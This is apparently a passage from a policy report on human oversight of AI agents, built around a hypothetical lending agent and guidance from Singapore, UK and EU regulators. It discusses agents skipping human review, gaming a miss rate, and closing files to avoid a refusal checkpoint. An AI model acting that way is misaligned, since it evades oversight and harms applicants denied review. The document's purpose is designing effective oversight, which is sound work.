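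A model that can answer more questions correctly will not necessarily detect the ones it can't. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers (79%) and had the best net score (67), which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, had a hallucination rate of 8%, among the lowest.

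Models have improved over the past year. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one when Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in the meantime, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that progress has reversed.

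These results show that a provider cannot infer from a model's general ability that it will refer the right cases. The provider has to test the model at the setting it plans to use, on the kind of case the model will handle. The figures do not predict how many bad loans an agent would miss, because the benchmark tests what a model can recall, whereas the lender's agent works from payslips and bank statements and can look things up. A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, much as an agent can lower its miss rate by referring too many cases.

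### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's study of Claude Code comes closer to self-triggered review, because it also compared how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. The comparison used 500,000 interactive sessions, grouped by the complexity of the user's goal. Clarification requests and interruptions both became more common as tasks got harder, but the requests increased faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, which CFA UK reposted.

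None of this gives a miss rate. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to know every moment when the agent should have stopped, including those when it kept going and the user did not stop it. The comparison does not measure precision either, because Anthropic did not check how many of the questions were necessary.

Users' reasons for interrupting partly show what the agent missed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Claude itself, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked before continuing. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users can interrupt only when they notice something, so this evidence leaves out the errors they didn't notice, which matter most when looking for cases the agent should have referred.

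Interruptions are also likely to be better evidence in programming than in lending, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take considerable effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

The number of interventions is ambiguous too. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But if the lender's referrals fell by the same proportion, from 500 to about 300, nobody could tell without an audit whether the agent had become more accurate or was just referring fewer of the cases it should.

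Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder tasks. Claude estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. An agent's failure to ask may therefore do the most damage on complex tasks, where a person is less likely to notice it.

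### Why a lack of alerts can look like safety

Providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and the EDPS paper describes several experiments on it. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. An officer could be misled in the same way if the agent referred an application with a short, plausible reason that drew attention to the wrong document.

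The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested decisions closer to the lender's in field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025). Some professionals received no AI recommendations, and the rest received them from either a system designed to reduce bias or a version that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The lender therefore cannot assume that an officer will decide a referred application fairly. If auditors share the officers' priorities, they may fail to count an unfair refusal as an error.

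In all these experiments, people either received a recommendation or were deciding a case in front of them. In an unreferred case, the overseer has no recommendation to question and may never open the file. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists often understand automation bias as missing or misplaced attention. That understanding fits unreferred cases better than Article 14's definition does.

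The EDPS also warns that vigilance declines when obvious failures are rare. On the lender's figures, a head of credit who opened ten unreferred files a day would come across an error about once every 12 working days. After several weeks of nearly always correct files, checking would feel like a waste of time, and they might check less carefully or stop. The agent would still be making 80 errors a month that nobody else was looking for.

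Airport security has a partial remedy called threat image projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether they noticed. Faulty files planted among the unreferred cases could work the same way if auditors came across an error every day or two. The lender could also use them to measure how many errors auditors notice, which it needs to know to interpret a clean audit. The planted files would have to look realistic and be kept out of the real results.

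Training may also help. According to research cited by the EDPS, people who encounter a system's failures during training show less automation bias afterwards. The lender's training could usefully include applications the agent decided wrongly without referring them, since officers will rarely see these in their daily work.

### How too many referrals weaken review

A lender that discovers a 40% miss rate might tell the agent to refer more cases. Suppose referrals rise from 500 to 2,000 a month, and the errors among them rise from 120 to 140. The miss rate falls to 30%, but precision drops from 24% to 7%. If the lender hires no more officers, they have five minutes for each file instead of 20.

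Officers could end up correcting fewer errors than before. If they catch 90% of the errors when they have 20 minutes, they correct 108 of the original 120. If they catch only 60% in five minutes, they correct 84 of the 140. These catch rates are assumptions, but the lender can measure its own by having a second officer recheck a sample of referred files without seeing the first officer's decision.

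Low precision may also make officers read referrals less carefully. An officer has good reason to look for errors when one referral in four contains one, but when only one in 14 does, approving the agent's proposal will usually be right, and a tired officer may start to do it by habit. The EDPS wants auditors to assess the risk of this "alert fatigue". It also argues that when someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than people could handle, as well as why that person failed.

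Referring the right files can help more than referring more files. If audits show that most missed errors involve self-employed applicants, the lender could have the system send all their applications to staff and ask the provider to reduce referrals for address mismatches that almost never matter. The number of referred files might stay near 500 while the miss rate fell. The lender would then have to keep auditing address mismatches.

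### Testing the people as well as the system

Oversight is ineffective if officers approve whatever reaches them, even when the miss rate is low. The empirical tests of overseers that Langer and colleagues describe would show whether officers do this, and could also compare oversight designs. The lender might give half its officers the agent's reasons at the start and the other half the reasons only after they have reached a view, then see which group corrects more planted errors.

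Langer and colleagues wrote a position paper with no test results of its own, and they acknowledge several difficulties with testing. Good studies need people trained in psychology or in how humans work with computers, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies may find the testing too expensive. Langer and colleagues suggest adding empirical tests where a checklist does not give a clear answer.

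A checklist could not show the lender that errors reach a person, so the lender would need an audit or planted cases to check this. It could repeat the planted cases after every update to the agent, since this takes little staff time, and test its officers once or twice a year.

Some errors will remain disputed however much the lender tests. Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so two competent auditors may disagree about whether a refusal was wrong. The lender should record these disagreements separately, because counting them all as correct decisions would make its error rate look lower than it is.

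### What a lender could show an authority

If a market surveillance authority asked whether the lender's oversight was effective, the lender could present four kinds of record:

- *Audit results.* These should give the number of unreferred cases examined, how the lender chose them, the errors found and the range of error rates compatible with the result. "No errors in 300 cases" should appear beside the 1% limit. The lender should report approvals and refusals separately, as well as any group it sampled more heavily.
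- *Logs of unreferred cases.* With a complete log, the authority could draw its own random sample and would not have to rely on the lender's.
- *Override rates.* The lender should show how often officers depart from the agent's proposals, by officer and by type of case, together with the time they spend on each file.
- *Changes to the rule.* Besides who made each change and why, the record should give the number of referrals and the estimated miss rate before and after.

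A low override rate can be a sign of weak review. At the lender, officers who judged every referral correctly would overrule the agent in 24% of cases. If one officer overrules it in 25% of cases and a colleague with similar files in 2%, the colleague is probably approving proposals without much scrutiny. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how independently officers were judging. Staff may also agree for reasons unrelated to the case. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, some local managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding the software.

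A high override rate shows that officers often disagree with the agent about the files they receive, but it doesn't prove that oversight is good. The rate would stay the same if errors among unreferred cases doubled, so an authority should also ask for the audit results.

The AI Act does not set a maximum miss rate, so the lender has to justify its own limit. It should set the limit before the audit so that it cannot fit the limit to the result, as the researchers in the MASAI breast screening trial did for interval cancers. For example, the lender could commit to sending all refusals to staff if an audit suggested more than 50 wrong outcomes a month among unreferred cases. To show with 95% confidence that it was within that limit, it would need to audit about 570 files and find no wrong outcomes.

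## What regulators say about AI agents that call for human review

The AI Act leaves the lender to justify its own limit on missed errors. Some regulators have started giving more specific advice on where an AI agent working through a long task should stop and wait for a person. Someone writing an escalation rule needs to know from this advice whether people must fix the approval points in advance, whether the agent may add others, and whether it may skip any.

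### What binding law already implies

Neither the EU AI Act nor the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act expressly addresses agentic AI, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The general duties still apply to agents, but they only partly settle whether an agent may decide when it is overseen.

Data protection law doesn't require a company to decide in advance when a person must approve an AI agent's actions. A significant decision made without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, whether the agent skipped a planned review or nobody planned one. An agent may add any number of reviews, and a review it adds can count as human involvement if the reviewer actually makes the decision.

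The AI Act is stricter about agents skipping human review. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for constraints that the system cannot override, and a checkpoint is not such a constraint if the agent can get past it by argument. Apart from the two-person check on biometric matches, the Act does not list the points at which a high-risk agent must stop for review.

### Who defines the checkpoints in Singapore

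Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published more detailed advice on 22 January 2026, in a framework that Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes as the world's first specifically for AI agents. The government presents the framework as guidance (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), so "should" in it creates no legal duty.

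The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May and takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. It makes the organisation responsible for defining the checkpoints that need human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
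- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that users pick for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

People set all four in advance, but some more precisely than others. Software can recognise a payment without judgement, but to recognise unusual behaviour it has to compare the agent's actions with what agents normally do. In that case, people choose the standard and the software determines which actions meet it.

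IMDA lets users add checkpoints because some accept more risk than others. This works well when the user bears the consequences, as when someone's agent shops for them. But the lender's applicants bear the consequences of a refusal, while the lender chooses the settings. A lender that wants quick answers has little reason to add a checkpoint for refusals.

In one of the framework's case studies, a private bank owned by OCBC, a Singaporean bank, uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff review the work at set points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents. The agents do not decide whether to accept the customer. Because the review points are set in advance, the agents have little need to call for review themselves, but this arrangement also saves less labour than the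 lender's agent, which completes 95% of applications alone.

### Extra stops and skipped stops

In its section on human oversight, IMDA says that organisations and users define checkpoints, and it gives the agent no such role. But its sample technical controls include prompting an agent to summarise its understanding of a task and request clarification before proceeding. IMDA therefore seems to welcome extra stops by the agent, as long as they supplement the checkpoints people have set.

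CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can reinstate a review that a user has switched off. A user can approve a type of command once so that later commands of that type run without further approval. According to the case study, the software can still require fresh approval if one of those later commands looks suspicious. For example, a user who has approved a command that fetches documentation from a website would get a new request if a similar command would also write an unexpected file.

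An agent may skip human review, so IMDA recommends testing before deployment whether it routes actions to a human when it is supposed to. IMDA also prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt, especially for riskier actions. For example, an organisation that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should block the tool, because the agent may disregard an instruction.

IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it, or when the agent attempts something new that the organisation has no approval policy for. The second default is especially useful for agents, because they may find ways of doing a task that the policies don't cover. Such an action is then delayed instead of going ahead without review.

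An agent that escalates only on its own judgement would fit this advice badly. IMDA accepts that some limits are less reliable than fixed ones, but wants organisations to compensate with more monitoring or human review. It suggests automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, statistical methods that detect unusual sequences of actions, and agents that monitor other agents. The lender could use all of these and still depend on software to flag what its officers should check, so it would also need random audits like those German tax law requires.

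Describing an agent by its general level of autonomy doesn't help much either. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only observing. At the third degree, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, and at the fourth it needs none, though someone may audit its actions later. The lender's agent is at the third degree for the applications it refers and at the fourth for the rest. If the agent itself decides which applications to refer, it also decides how much human involvement each applicant gets.

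### The UK regulator's report of January 2026

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined AI agents in a report that looked two to five years ahead. In the closing section, *Next steps*, the ICO described the report as early-stage thinking and asked readers not to treat it as guidance or as a statement of what it expects. The report therefore does not require approval points, but it shows how the ICO understood them.

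*Data protection and privacy risks*, another part of the ICO's report, describes agents that must ask for permission when people have decided they should. The ICO observed that many agents under development let the person or organisation deploying them set limits. For example, someone could authorise an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount and require it to seek permission to spend more. A developer could also make an agent ask before it accesses personal information. In both examples, the agent has no choice about whether to stop once the condition is met.

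The ICO was less confident that people could keep doing this, because what a user wants becomes harder to specify fully as agents gain more freedom and work in less predictable surroundings. The best argument for letting an agent add its own stops is that nobody can write a condition for a situation they did not foresee. But the ICO also expected agents to misinterpret instructions in such situations. Relying on an agent's own stops is therefore risky, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may not realize that it needs to ask.

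An agent may, for example, infer sensitive data, such as that someone is ill, even though its task has nothing to do with health. Suppose the lender's agent sees monthly payments to a kidney clinic and lowers its estimate of the applicant's future income. The lender set its approval points assuming that the agent would look only at finances. The decision now relies on health data, so UK law restricts automating it. The ICO suggested technical measures to limit an agent's ability to make such inferences. A lender could have separate software remove clinic payments before the agent reads the bank statement. This would protect the applicant even if the agent did not recognise the problem.

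The regulator also doubted whether organisations could monitor a growing number of agents, and thought they might need supervisor agents. A supervisor agent could catch cases that the acting agent should have referred to a human. The lender would also have to measure how often the supervisor agent missed such cases, and would still need a human overseer.

### From the regulators' joint paper to a call for evidence

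In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) published draft guidance on automated decisions, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published its own advice. Both touch on AI agents. According to *What new ICO and CMA guidance means* (Gray and Lethaby, 2026), the CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would for an employee. This comparison doesn't establish when the agent should ask for help, because an employer can let a trusted employee decide that and still be responsible for the employee's mistakes.

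On 31 March these two regulators joined the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator, Ofcom, in publishing *The Future of Agentic AI*. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), their paper describes five levels of autonomy, and all four regulators agree in it that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents.

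The data protection regulator (still abbreviated ICO) then opened a call for evidence on 8 October. Its 37-page document covers six themes, including automated decision-making. For each, it sets out the challenge the regulator sees, its expectations and the evidence it wants. Rijo notes that the document creates no binding rules, but shows where the regulator is likely to draw lines on agents' permissions and logs.

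Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence under the six themes, five of them on automated decisions. The most specific of the five is about how logging supports compliant multi-stage decisions. A useful answer from the lender would show which steps shaped each applicant's outcome and where a person could still have changed it. Because the regulator is asking, it presumably has not decided which records it will accept.

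Other requests are for tamper-resistant records that identify the agent behind each action, and for audit trails that show whose data an agent used. These help investigators check for skipped reviews. If a lender's rule sends every loan above €25,000 to an officer, an investigator could compare those loans with the officers' decisions. When an agent decides for itself which cases to refer, there is no list of cases it should have referred, so even a perfect log would not reveal a missed referral until someone examined the case.

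When the call opened, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The Information Commission's Office applied the same principle to advertising on 13 November, writing that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent run or optimise a campaign, and that organisations need to show appropriate understanding and oversight of their systems as automation increases. Under the same principle, a lender could hardly defend a missed referral on the grounds that its agent did not request human review.

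The call closed on 20 November. The regulator plans to use the responses in its guidance and in the statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. It will take the code into account when it enforces the law. In May, the ICO (2026) included both the code and dedicated guidance on agentic AI in its plans for 2026/27. The code was still in preparation a week before the call closed. For now, a UK lender has no binding code on which approval points to fix or how far an agent may add to them.

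The legislation may also change. In a separate call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, the UK Government says that agentic AI highlights tensions with existing data regulation and asks what those tensions are. If ministers relaxed the rules on automated decisions, the regulator might have to revise its code.

### Statements from authorities in the EU

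Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for a number of global technology companies. On 4 December 2026 it reported on talks with some of them about AI agents that connect to email and private messages. Several had planned to train their models on data from those messages. The regulator says in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that it has secured commitments from the companies not to do it.

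The Data Protection Commission limits the statement to model training and says it is still assessing other issues with agents, together with other European data protection authorities. The statement does not address approval points, including whether people must set them or whether an agent may add or skip any.

One of its concerns nevertheless bears on who should set the checkpoints. When someone connects an agent to their messages, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read what they send. A user might require the agent to ask before spending money, but not before reading a friend's message about a divorce, and the friend has no say in the settings. Checkpoints that users define therefore give third parties weak protection, so someone other than the user has to set the minimum.

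Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* reports the ICO's concern that errors could cascade through several decisions before anyone spots them. This is a reason for having people approve an agent's work at early steps. If an agent misreads an income figure at the first step, the credit score, affordability calculation and draft letter may all contain the same mistake. An officer who checks only the final proposal could miss it because the three documents agree with one another.

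AESIA, the Spanish agency, usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses. If the lender did this, its agent could not leave any action unreviewed and would have little reason to request extra review. This approach also avoids a problem with any list of important actions, which is that actions that look unimportant can lead to an important outcome.

### When small steps add up to a refusal

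Suppose the lender requires an officer to approve every refusal. A self-employed designer applies for €6,000. The agent asks for her tax return on the first day and a more recent bank statement on the fourth, and she sends both. On the eighth day it asks for a letter from her accountant, who is on holiday. After ten days without a reply, it closes the file as incomplete. She has no loan, but the agent has not recorded a refusal, so no officer has seen her application.

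None of these steps is unreasonable on its own, and a careful officer might also have asked for the letter. But suppose 10% of the people who receive each request give up. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 would drop out after one request and 271 after three (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If the agent typically asks salaried people for one document and self-employed people for three, self-employed people drop out almost three times as often, yet the lender's refusal statistics show no difference between the groups.

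This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent rewarded for finishing applications without involving the officers may learn that it needs approval to refuse an application but not to close the file. A stricter rule on refusals gives the agent more to gain by closing files instead.

A court could well find that the lender took a solely automated decision when it closed the designer's file. The agent chose how many documents to request and when to stop waiting, and those choices determined whether she got a loan. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked beyond the last formal step to what had determined the refusal. The UK regulator's draft guidance likewise treats a hospital's automatic triage as a decision, even though the software does not treat patients. The lender could argue that it made no decision and only asked for evidence, as lenders do, which she did not supply. That would be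 a good argument if the agent had asked once for a payslip that every applicant must provide, but it is weaker when the agent itself chooses how much to ask for and how long to wait.

Having an officer approve the closure would not necessarily solve the problem. The officer would see a missing letter and a missed deadline, and would probably agree to close the file. To be meaningfully involved, the officer would have to see that the designer had answered two earlier requests promptly, and ask whether the third was necessary. IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs makes sense for single actions, but when the harm comes from a series of actions, a short approval request can leave out the fact that would change the officer's mind. Adding a line such as "third request, two answered" might be enough.

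The checkpoints in Singapore's framework would catch some versions of this case. IMDA counts sending communications as an irreversible action, so under a literal reading an officer would have to approve every request for a document. If the agent sent 2,000 requests a month and each took two minutes to check, the checks would take about 67 hours a month. Nearly every request would be harmless, so officers would soon approve them by habit. The lender would probably exempt routine letters, and the sequence would then go through without an officer's approval.

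The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is more promising. If the median applicant receives one request, a third request could count as an outlier and go to an officer. But this depends on the software comparing the designer with all applicants. If it compares the designer only with other self-employed applicants, who also receive three requests, it would raise no alert, because the agent treats the whole group this way.

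Spending limits have the same weakness. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before any purchase above £500, much as in the UK regulator's example. The agent could make 12 purchases of £450 and spend £5,400 without asking. A £500 limit on total spending would stop it at the second purchase. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses a limit on the total for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits.

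Totals are harder to define for decisions about people, but the lender can count steps for each applicant. It could fix these conditions in advance and have separate software enforce them:

- Any application that ends without a loan goes to an officer first, whatever reason the agent records.
- The agent needs approval to ask the same applicant for a third document.
- The officer's screen shows every request the agent has made to the applicant, with the dates of the replies.

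The first condition would be the most reliable because it depends on the outcome, so the agent could not avoid review by taking another route. It resembles California's rule for health insurers, which covers delays and modifications of care as well as denials. If the agent closed 400 files a month as incomplete, spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would take about 133 hours. The lender could reduce this by letting the agent close files without review when the applicant had never replied to a first request for a standard document.

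These conditions also require records that track each applicant across agents. If one agent requests documents, another sends reminders and a third closes old files, each agent's log will show only ordinary work. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents that jointly influence the decision as one system, so the provider could not assess each one separately. The software that counts requests would also have to combine the agents' logs while the application was still open, because combining them a year later might explain the outcome but would be too late to prevent it.

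The agent could still pause for human review at additional points. For example, if the accountant's automatic reply gives a return date, the agent might ask an officer to extend the deadline. That would help the designer, and neither data protection law nor Singapore's framework prevents it. But the lender could not rely on the agent to do this, because nothing would prompt an agent that had learned to close such files to ask.

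The designer may also be unable to use her right to a human review, because a letter telling her that her file is incomplete does not reveal that software closed it or that she can ask a person to look again. If the closure is a solely automated decision with significant effects, data protection law entitles her to that information. The lender should therefore send the same notice for a closed file as for a refusal, and include the name of the missing document and a way to reach an officer.
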